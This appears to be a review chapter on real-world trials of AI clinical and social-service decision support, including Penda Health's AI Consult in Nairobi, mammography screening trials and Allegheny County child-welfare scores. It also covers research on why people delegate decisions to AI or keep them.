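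### Checking clinicians' notes in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship and treats everything from fevers to high blood pressure. While the officer types, a tool called AI Consult sends the notes, without the patient's identity, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. It does this each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the history, the tests, the diagnosis or the drugs. The answer comes back as a colour:

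- Green means that the model has no concerns.
- Yellow means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. The officer must acknowledge the warning before going on, but can leave the decision as it is.

The officer therefore commits to a judgement before the AI comments on it, as in a judge-first experiment. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case in which the clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow alert pointed out his fast heart rate. She listened to his chest and heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

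Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) studied 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. Penda had given the tool to about half of its officers, chosen at random. 108 doctors, who did not know which officers had the tool, graded the notes from 5,666 of the visits. The error rates below are calculated from the published reductions and cover the main study period, which followed a month of familiarisation.

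| Kind of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

This is augmentation in ordinary clinics, but the doctors graded the visit notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to write fuller notes. An officer who asks every mother how long the fever has lasted may write down the answer only when the tool prompts it. That could explain some of the large improvement in history-taking, but it is less likely to explain the drop in wrong drugs. Two doctors grading the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, though such disagreement tends to hide a real difference between groups rather than create a false one. OpenAI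 paid for the study, chose the graders and took part in the analysis.

In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, both for officers who could see the warnings and for the comparison group, whose warnings were hidden. Penda then made the tool faster, had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how they ranked against their peers. That share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% lower afterwards. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have depended on management as well as on the model.

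Patients treated with AI Consult reported about the same recovery as those treated without it. When Penda phoned eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

A larger study of patient outcomes followed at 16 Penda clinics. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers. A treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

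After adjustment for clinic and officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, which is the decrease Michigan Public reports. The adjustment could reverse the direction of the raw difference because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another supplied 90 and 585. If some clinics see sicker patients or report more failures, the raw rates partly reflect differences between clinics. The confidence interval for the adjusted figure runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

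The trial doesn't rule out a difference in failures either. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from advice that officers are free to ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Alastair Denniston, another researcher, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary-care patients have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change their outcomes very little.

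As in the earlier study, the notes improved. Six Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were 1.74 times as high with AI Consult. The odds for the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. But the researchers found no clear difference in particular treatments, including antibiotics for fever, malaria drugs, and the care of high blood pressure and child malnutrition. Some of these groups were small, but the results still leave it unclear how much care changed along with the notes.

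The reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the reviewers considered the officers' response justified in only 284. Since they judged over 90% of the advice sound, most of the unjustified responses were probably under-reliance. The trial added no incentives to use AI Consult, so officers may have had less encouragement to use it than in the earlier study.

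Spending on antibiotics was about 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, and the model cost 4 cents. This difference favours adoption even without better health, but it leaves out what Penda spent on building and maintaining the system.

### Tools that doctors have to open

AI Consult comments without being asked, but a tool that doctors have to open can fail because nobody opens it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports a four-week evaluation of SHAKED, which combines several language models, in a busy hospital emergency department. Only one of the department's two parallel units had the tool, and together the units treated 1,138 patients. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate.

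Even so, doctors' use of the tool fell from 68% to 30% over the study. The odds that a doctor would open it also fell by 28% with each additional hour of a shift. At that rate, a doctor who opens it for half of her patients at the start of a shift would open it for about 12% of them six hours later.

Yesil blames fatigue, which is plausible, but a shift also brings crowding, handovers and a backlog of unfinished cases, any of which could have the same effect. Doctors were also selective, perhaps sensibly, and their odds of using the tool were about three times as high for radiology consultations. Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with SHAKED, but that difference could be due to chance. None of these figures measures how well patients recovered.

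Some AI systems start an action themselves or appear inside a step that staff already have to complete. At one hospital, an AI system called the emergency team automatically when an inpatient seemed to be deteriorating. An evaluation found more calls to the team and fewer deaths (summarised in Xi, 2026, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*). In another evaluation, emergency nurses were given an AI estimate while they decided how urgently each patient needed care. The nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster (Xi, 2026, *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*).

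*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 systematic review, found the same contrast between systems built into the workflow and passive alerts. Its most striking example is a US study of 6,848 pneumonia patients, in which the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower with decision support. But a hospital that rebuilds its workflow around an AI system usually trains its staff and revises its procedures at the same time, so the model may account for only part of the improvement.

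### Sorting and reading mammograms

Breast screening has the best evidence, partly because screening programmes already follow large numbers of women. In Sweden's standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to that procedure or to one in which an AI program first scored the images. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read the images with low or intermediate scores, two read those with high scores, and the radiologists also saw the program's findings.

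*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of examinations in the trial's AI group had only one reader each. That makes roughly 110 readings per 100 women instead of 200, a 45% reduction, close to the 44% the trial recorded. Radiologists in the AI group also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women against 5.0, according to Sánchez (2026) in *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning.

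AI-supported screening could find more cancers overall and still miss dangerous ones, because the sorting might send a dangerous tumour to a single reader who overlooks it. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are found after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. They had decided beforehand to accept the new procedure if its rate was no more than 20% higher than the standard one. The estimated rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI-supported screening passed, although the upper end of the interval was close to the limit.

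Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer in both groups. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5% with AI support. But every cancer found raises sensitivity, whether or not finding it helps the woman. For every 10,000 women, AI-supported screening found about 14 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only about two. Some of the other 12 would presumably have appeared at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Others may have been growing too slowly ever to cause harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. Sánchez notes that the trial measured neither this overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

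Evaluations elsewhere also found more cancers with AI:

| Programme | Comparison | Cancers found per 1,000, without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (MASAI) | Randomised trial | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| South Korea (AI-STREAM) | Prospective study, one radiologist per scan | 5.01 | 5.70 |
| Germany (PRAIM) | Routine screening of 463,094 women | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Denmark | Routine screening | 7.0 | 8.2 |

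The Korean figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the German and Danish ones from *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The Swedish trial randomised the women, and the Korean study compared readings of the same women's mammograms with and without AI. The German and Danish studies did neither, so differences between the women or the radiologists may account for part of the gain in those two countries.

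None of these rows shows synergy, because none includes the AI working alone. The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD comes closer to testing for it. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists, and the AI without either radiologist found 0.98 times as many. The confidence intervals overlap, so the study gives little reason to think the radiologist added much to detection. But screening also has to avoid false alarms, and radiologists in the study still discussed the flagged scans before recalling anyone.

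AI can also select patients for further tests. In the ScreenTrustMRI trial, it selected women with clear-looking mammograms but a seemingly high risk of breast cancer. Hall (2026), in *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI*, reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who then had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence for scanning the women the AI selects, but it does not by itself show that the AI selects them better than another method would, such as choosing women with dense breast tissue.

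The next large results will come from EDITH, a trial of AI-assisted breast cancer screening. Britain's National Health Service has begun recruiting for it and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) puts the cost at £10 million over three years.

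### Wrong scores in child-welfare screening

Outside medicine, a software fault provided a useful test of whether professionals notice bad advice. Call workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. Since 2016 they have seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates the risk that the child will later be removed from home. For a time the system miscalculated some of its inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) calculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions.

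The workers changed their decisions after the tool arrived, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They had information that the score did not reflect, including what the caller had just told them. This is a real-world example of Meehl's broken leg, and it is a more favourable result for human oversight than those of many laboratory experiments. But a "wrong" score here means one that differed from the model's intended output, so the study does not show that the workers' decisions kept more children safe.

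Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) later studied fairness in the same county in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, analysing four years of decisions and interviewing workers. Following the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between the investigation rates of Black and white children, and the workers reduced it to 9%. The workers said they considered each family's situation as a whole and made allowances for the tool's limitations. A smaller disparity does not necessarily mean more accurate decisions, and the children's later safety is hard to compare because an investigation changes what happens to a child.

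A randomised trial can deal with that problem by comparing all the children in each arm. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in child protection that found fewer hospitalisations for injuries among children whose cases went to teams with access to an algorithm's prediction. The trial in the Dane County court also followed people after the decision, but found no significant improvement from showing judges a risk assessment.

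### Unaided skill after months with AI

Most of these studies are too short to show whether professionals lose skills they no longer practise, which Bainbridge warned would happen to operators of automated plants. Colonoscopy offers a way to check. Doctors measure its quality by the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen raises this rate. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which it rose from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. In the first trial, the increase came mostly from small growths. These gains do not show how well the same endoscopists work without the marks.

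Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI in late 2021. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

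A drop of six points in three months would be alarming if AI had caused it, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed in those months. The centres performed 795 of the study's colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 1,382 after, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed. The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find. Even when the endoscopists used AI in the later period, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, less than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since AI raised detection in the randomised trials, something else may have lowered the rate for all the later patients. Loss of skill could also have lowered detection both with and without AI. To separate these explanations, the study would have needed to include similar centres that had not introduced AI.

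Little evidence has appeared since. Sánchez, who searched the literature up to August 2026, still relies on this one study as evidence of lost skill and classes the finding as a signal rather than a demonstrated effect.

The results from the Nairobi clinics suggest the opposite. Korom and colleagues recorded how often the first AI check in a visit came back red, before the officer had received any advice on that patient. Among officers who could see the warnings, the share of visits with a red first check fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Among officers who couldn't, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The officers who saw the warnings seem to have learned from the corrections, but they may partly have learned to write notes that the tool wouldn't flag, and nobody tested them after taking the tool away.

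The two tools also leave different amounts of work to the clinician. An endoscopist can search less carefully when the screen marks every suspicious spot, but a clinical officer has to write down a diagnosis before AI Consult reacts to it. This might explain why the endoscopists appeared to lose skill and the clinical officers to gain it, although two studies of different work in different countries are not enough to establish that.

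### How the field differs from the laboratory

In an experiment, researchers can make sure everyone receives the advice, but in a clinic it has to arrive in time and someone has to read it. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, but found in early use that answers often came after the clinical officer had already explained the plan to the patient. Officers there may see five or six patients an hour. A tool that would correct ten errors in 100 cases if doctors always read its advice will correct about three if they read it in only 30 of those cases, assuming the 30 are typical.

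The mix of cases differs even more. Every vignette in a diagnostic trial contains a diagnosis worth finding, and researchers often choose difficult ones. In the MASAI trial, more than 99% of women had no cancer to find, and at Penda 98% of patients recovered without a treatment failure. A model can therefore perform as well in the clinic as in the laboratory and still produce a benefit too small for an ordinary trial to detect.

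Some differences between real cases and vignettes could favor the human-AI team. The call workers in Allegheny County and the officers in Nairobi could ask for facts that a vignette leaves out. They also had to live with the consequences of a mistake, which might make professionals check advice more carefully or make them afraid to overrule it. None of these field studies isolates the effect of real stakes.

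In some fields, only a minority of studies have taken place in live services. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine*, a 2026 review, found that only eight of its 20 studies had tested a tool in a live or prospective setting, and most took place at a single centre. Even live studies often measure only what is quick to count, such as the length of a stay or the quality of a note. Agweyu and colleagues consider it an open problem which outcome to measure for a tool that advises on every kind of illness. A measure tied to one disease misses most of what such a tool does, while deaths and hospital admissions are so rare in primary care that their trial of more than 9,000 patients recorded only 33.

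## What leads people to hand a decision to an AI, or to keep it?

People hand over a decision mainly when they expect the AI to do better than they would, though they often misjudge the AI, themselves or both. They may also keep a decision because they want some say in the result, or hand it over to avoid responsibility for it.

A radiologist who delegates all of Friday night's images to the wrist program must decide before she sees any of its diagnoses, so she can rely only on what she believes about the program, her own skill and what will happen if the program is wrong. Some researchers study such choices by asking people what they would do in an imagined case. Others make pay, the result of a competition or a stranger's welfare depend on the choice, which can change what people choose.

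### Aversion and appreciation

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published experiments in which people made forecasts, such as how well business school applicants would do as students. Some participants first watched a statistical model make forecasts and saw the results. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a person's, often their own. Participants who had watched the model chose it less often than the others did, although its errors were smaller than people's. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake. The researchers called this algorithm aversion, and the term now covers any tendency to reject an algorithm's advice when one would accept the same advice from a person.

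The same three researchers found a partial remedy in 2018. Participants, again paid for accuracy, were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. The size of the adjustment allowed made little difference, so people seemed to want some control over the result but not to need much.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported an opposite tendency in 2019, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw a piece of advice and estimated again. The advice was identical for everyone, but the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some participants and to other people for the rest. They measured its influence like this:

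weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Laypeople gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Weight is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, sees advice of 80 and settles on 74 has given the advice a weight of 0.4.

These findings are compatible because the situations differed. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail, while aversion in the 2015 experiments appeared after people had seen the model fail. Logg's participants could also move part of the way towards the advice, while Dietvorst's had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all. Finally, many of Dietvorst's participants were comparing the model with themselves, and Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when the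 alternative was the participant's own estimate instead of another person's.

Expertise also affects whether people accept an AI's advice. In Logg and colleagues' research, national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than laypeople did, which made their judgments less accurate. The pattern was similar in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where ear specialists diagnosed an image, saw an AI's diagnosis and then decided again. When the two diagnoses differed, professors accepted the AI's in 66% of cases, senior residents in 84% and junior residents in 80%. When professors rejected the AI's diagnosis, their final answer was right in only 11 of 26 cases, although they may have had good reason to be more selective.

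Nobody in the ear study received advice from a colleague, so we can't tell whether the professors distrusted AI in particular or advice in general. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study that compared AI and human advice among internal-medicine faculty. They rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a human specialist's, and they adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was an AI or a human. This suggests that experienced doctors don't necessarily discount advice because it comes from an AI. However, these doctors could read the advice before acting on it, so the result doesn't show that they would let the AI decide.

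People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on the kind of task. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on algorithms for tasks they saw as subjective. Patients also resisted medical AI partly because they feared it would overlook what was unusual about them.

### Beliefs about the AI's accuracy

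A person who can delegate case by case should do so when the AI is more likely to be right than she is. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, tested how closely people follow this rule. Their 240 participants, who could earn a bonus for good performance, worked with what looked like one AI assistant on three tasks of ten cases each: checking grammar, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. For each case, they either answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer. The researchers had scripted the AI to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures.

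Before each choice, participants rated how likely the AI was to be right and how confident they were in themselves. Both ratings predicted whether they delegated. By the published estimates, rating the AI ten points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, and rating their own confidence ten points higher lowered the odds by about 14%. People who scored higher on AI literacy did not delegate reliably more or less, but they began each task with slightly higher expectations of the AI, as did people who generally trust automation.

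Participants carried their beliefs about the AI from one task to the next. A participant who rated the AI ten points higher than another did at the end of one task rated it about three points higher at the start of the next. Biswas and colleagues treat this as an error, because the AI's accuracy at grammar did not predict its accuracy with pictures. But participants could not know that, and someone using an assistant for a new task could reasonably treat its earlier performance as weak evidence. The habit is still risky, because a radiologist who has learned to rely on a program for wrists may expect too much of it when her hospital starts using it for hips.

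Participants also changed their minds slowly. The researchers compared each change of belief with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, would prescribe:

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of outcomes seen so far, and n₀ is the number of earlier observations the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose someone starts out believing the AI is right 60% of the time, as firmly as if she had already seen nine cases. If the AI gets the first case wrong, her belief should change by (0 − 0.6) / (9 + 1) = −0.06, to 54%. Participants changed their beliefs by about half as much as the rule prescribes, so she would end up at about 57%.

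The researchers calculated n₀ by asking each participant what she would believe after one right or one wrong answer. Participants changed their beliefs less than these replies implied they would. Careless replies may explain some of the gap, because noise in n₀ makes people look slower to learn than they are.

The slow learning in the 2026 experiment may not contradict the 2015 experiments, in which seeing a model's mistakes was enough to put people off using it. The figure of one half averages over the AI's right and wrong answers, so it could hide a stronger reaction to mistakes. Dietvorst's participants also had to accept or reject the model for a whole set of forecasts, whereas participants in the 2026 experiment could decide case by case whether to delegate.

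### Taking a decision back

People in a working team can usually withdraw a decision they have delegated, so delegation is rarely a single choice. In the quiz tournament that Gor and colleagues studied, a moderator read out each question with the hardest clues first, and any player or AI agent could interrupt to answer. A correct answer earned ten points. A wrong interruption lost the team five points and barred it from answering that question. Teams could "mute" an AI teammate, which stopped it from interrupting for the rest of the game. One agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence after the beginning of a clue about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat. The correct answer was Christ, and the team muted the agent at once.

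An agent's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Teams also muted agents up to 30% more on subjects where AI was weak, such as music and spatial reasoning. Eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting than they would have by leaving their agents on. Together those teams gained 79% of what a team with perfect foresight could have gained. The ninth, a strong team, muted its agents too readily and lost points they would have won.

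Judged with knowledge of every future question and answer, only 9% of muting decisions came at the best possible moment, and 73% came too late. The late decisions don't necessarily show over-reliance, because a real team can't tell that an agent is unreliable until it has made some mistakes, so even a sensible team would usually act late by this standard. The 18% of decisions that came too early are harder to justify. On average, those teams muted an agent almost ten questions too soon in a game of twenty.

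The players saw the result of every answer within seconds. In a hospital, where feedback is slower, people would take longer to stop delegating.

### Misjudging one's own ability

Knowing how accurate the AI is doesn't help people much if they don't know how accurate they are themselves. Andreas Fügener and colleagues showed this in 2022 with an image-classification task. People could pass images to an AI that was better at the task than they were, yet they gained nothing from being able to delegate. They followed a reasonable plan of keeping the images they felt sure about, but they were poor judges of which images they would get right. They appreciated the AI's help, so aversion did not explain the result. When the AI chose which images to pass to people, the combination did better than the AI alone.

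A made-up example with wrist X-rays shows how much accuracy a team can lose when a person can't tell which cases to delegate. Suppose a program reads 90% of images correctly, whether they are easy or hard. A radiologist reads 98% of the easy half correctly and 62% of the hard half, for 80% overall. If she keeps the easy half and delegates the rest, the team reaches 94%, which is better than the program alone. If she can't tell easy images from hard ones and delegates half of them at random, the team reaches only 85%, which is worse than the program alone.

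In Biswas and colleagues' experiment, confidence made people keep decisions instead of delegating them to the AI. People who are confident when they shouldn't be will therefore keep decisions they should have delegated. Doctors can make this mistake too, as overconfident users of Prof. Valmed did.

A doctor who misjudges which cases she finds hard may have no idea that she does, because she will feel that she is delegating sensibly. A dislike of algorithms is easier to notice, since she could see that she never uses them. Better information about the AI would not correct her misjudgment of herself. She would need to see her own results on past cases, sorted by how sure she had been.

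### How much control people give up

How much people want to delegate to AI varies with the task, at least in surveys. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults who had used AI how much of a task they would want AI to do if it could do the whole task. Each person rated nine of 45 everyday and professional tasks on a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task).

| Area | Average answer | Wanted the AI to do the entire task |
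|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% |
| Work | 1.96 | 11.1% |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 | 10.4% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% |

In Wheeler and colleagues' study, trust was the strongest predictor of how much of a task people wanted an AI to do. A person who trusted the AI one point more on a five-point scale wanted about half a point more automation. People also wanted more automation if they had already used AI for that task or expected to save money, and less if they feared that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

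Respondents in this survey did not actually delegate any decisions. They reported their trust and their preference one after the other, so the link between the two may partly reflect a general liking for AI in that task. The stakes of a task, meaning how much people thought it affected their own or others' well-being, did not predict their preferences once the analysis adjusted for trust and the area of life. Stakes could still matter through their effect on trust, since high stakes may be why people trust AI less with their mental health than with a flight booking.

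Many respondents described partial delegation. One wanted the AI to find an appointment time but ask for approval before confirming it. Of the usable written answers, 48% asked the AI to carry out the task itself, 66% asked it to help, advise or work alongside them, and some asked for both. Only 9% explicitly reserved the right to review or approve. The true share could be higher because the question did not mention approval, but 9% is too low to support the claim that most people insist on the final word.

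*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* tested control more cleanly, because it kept the tasks the same while changing the AI's role. Its 121 participants considered six imagined tasks, including apologising to someone, screening job candidates and allocating a charitable donation. For each task, they could choose one of three AI advisers or none. Participants refused all three in 12% of choices when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act on their behalf. They refused in 27% of choices when the AI would draft a message that they could edit, though this involved different situations. Participants refused to let an AI act about as often when the task affected other people (40%) as when it was personal (37%).

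The three advisers also made it possible to ask whether people want an AI that reaches their decision or one that shares their reasons. Participants first filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then read eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or stay at home to prepare a presentation for work. For someone who puts caring for others above achievement, the advisers replied along these lines:

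| Adviser | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shares decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows that you care |
| Shares the decision only | Go to the party | Being reliable builds your reputation |
| Shares the reasons only | Stay at home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself |

When participants picked whom they would ask for advice, 40% of their choices went to the adviser that shared their reasons but not their decision, 31% to the one that shared both, and 29% to the one that shared only their decision. People may want advice partly to hear a case for the other option in terms they accept. None of the three advisers was a clear favourite when participants chose advisers for the six new tasks and for drafting messages.

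One weakness is that participants never said what they would do in the dilemmas. The researchers inferred each person's decision from the questionnaire, but someone who values friendship might still stay at home that night. Some participants who chose the supposedly dissenting adviser may therefore have chosen the one that agreed with them. The choices also had no consequences, since no adviser went on to send a message or reject a job candidate.

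For professionals, reputation may be another reason to keep a decision. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues randomly assigned 276 clinicians to read about a doctor who used no generative AI, used it as the main tool for a decision, or used it to check a decision. According to Medical Economics (2025), clinicians rated the doctor's skill and competence lower when AI was involved. The difference was largest when AI was the main tool and smaller when it only checked the decision. A doctor who expects this reaction from colleagues has a motive to decide for herself even where the AI is better. However, the experiment measured opinions of an imaginary doctor, so it doesn't show that real doctors delegate less as a result.

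### Moral decisions

People generally say they don't want machines to make moral decisions. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found this in 2018 for dilemmas in driving, law, medicine and the military, even when the machine's decision led to a good outcome. The next section covers how people choose between human and AI deciders in military triage.

People are also wary of moral advice from AI. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four studies with 2,604 participants. In one, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas, such as whether to divert poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one, and then read an adviser's recommendation. Half the participants believed the advisers were human experts and half believed they were AI systems, but the recommendations and reasons were the same. Participants trusted the AI less,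 were less willing to take its advice on other matters, and said they would blame someone more for following it.

Participants still distrusted the AI after agreeing with it. Those who had agreed with it on one dilemma were less likely to expect agreement on the next than those who had agreed with a human. They apparently suspected the AI had been right by luck.

Participants also put less trust in advisers, human or AI, that justified killing one person as serving the greater good. This held even after Myers and Everett adjusted for whether participants agreed with the recommendation. People expect AI to be utilitarian, judging actions by their total consequences, which may be one reason they distrust it. These findings are about opinions of imaginary advisers, since participants had no decision of their own to make.

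The pattern reversed when people had to decide. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between donations to two effective charities that reduce the risk of young children dying. One donation would buy a mosquito net for one child, and the other would buy vitamin A supplements for seven. The net donation would go ahead unless the participant switched to the other. Participants could also delegate the choice, either to an AI or to another participant, depending on their randomly assigned group. They knew they would not learn the result if they delegated. The researchers paid the donation for one participant in ten.

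The first experiment involved 800 people, mostly students. The second used larger samples from Germany and the United States and added a version in which no one paid anything. The table shows how many people delegated.

| Participants | Could delegate to an AI | Could delegate to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly students, real donations | 17.0% | 6.8% |
| Germany and US, real donations | 29.7% | 15.9% |
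| Germany and US, hypothetical donations | 25.9% | 20.7% |

In every group, most participants kept the decision, but participants were more willing to give it to an AI than to a person. In the first experiment, it made no significant difference whether they were choosing which charity would receive a donation or which donation to destroy.

When the donation was real rather than hypothetical, people were more willing to delegate to an AI and less willing to delegate to a person, which widened the AI's lead from about 5 points to 14. A purely hypothetical study would therefore have underestimated delegation to AI and overestimated delegation to people. The comparison is slightly uneven, because delegating saved effort only when the donation was real. Participants in the hypothetical version knew they would not have to choose a charity even if they kept the decision. But if effort explained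 the difference, real donations should also have increased delegation to people, and they reduced it.

Real stakes can't fully explain why these results contradict the earlier ones, because people already favoured the AI in the hypothetical version. Hüholt and Szech think the person's role explains it, since people who judge a moral decision from outside want a human to make it, whereas people who bear the burden themselves are glad to pass it on. The human's expertise may be just as important. The human adviser in Myers and Everett's study was a trained expert, while the human delegate in the donation experiments was another participant with no particular qualifications. Someone could consistently prefer an ethicist to an AI and an AI to a stranger. An experiment with real consequences and an expert as the human delegate would help to separate these explanations.

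### Shifting responsibility

People hand moral decisions to other people partly to shed responsibility. Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher showed in 2012 that third parties punish someone less for a selfish outcome if that person delegated the decision. Hüholt and Szech looked for the same motive in delegation to AI. In their second experiment, people who delegated rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower on a five-point scale than people who decided for themselves, and the drop was about 0.24 points larger when the delegate was an AI. Because participants chose whether to delegate, those who already felt less responsible may have been more likely to do it.

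The reasons that participants wrote down in the first experiment complicate this account. In groups of about 400 each, 12 people said they delegated to a person to hand over responsibility, and 13 gave this reason for delegating to an AI. They made up 44% of those who delegated to a person and 19% of those who delegated to an AI, because far more people delegated to the AI. Only one person chose a human delegate in the belief that the delegate would decide better, compared with 30 who chose an AI for that reason. So responsibility was a motive for delegating to either, but the AI's extra appeal came mainly from the belief that it would choose well.

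Participants may have held that belief because it was convenient. In the second experiment, all participants rated AI's ability to make such decisions. When they could delegate to an AI, the average rating was 2.81 out of 5 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When they could delegate to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were assigned to groups at random, so those who could delegate a real decision to an AI had no better reason to rate it highly. Hüholt and Szech conclude that these participants raised their opinion of AI to justify delegating, which was easy because nobody had told them how the AI worked or how good it was. The effect is small, and even the highest average is below the middle of the scale, but the result suggests that beliefs about an AI's accuracy are partly a result of wanting to delegate, as well as a cause of it.

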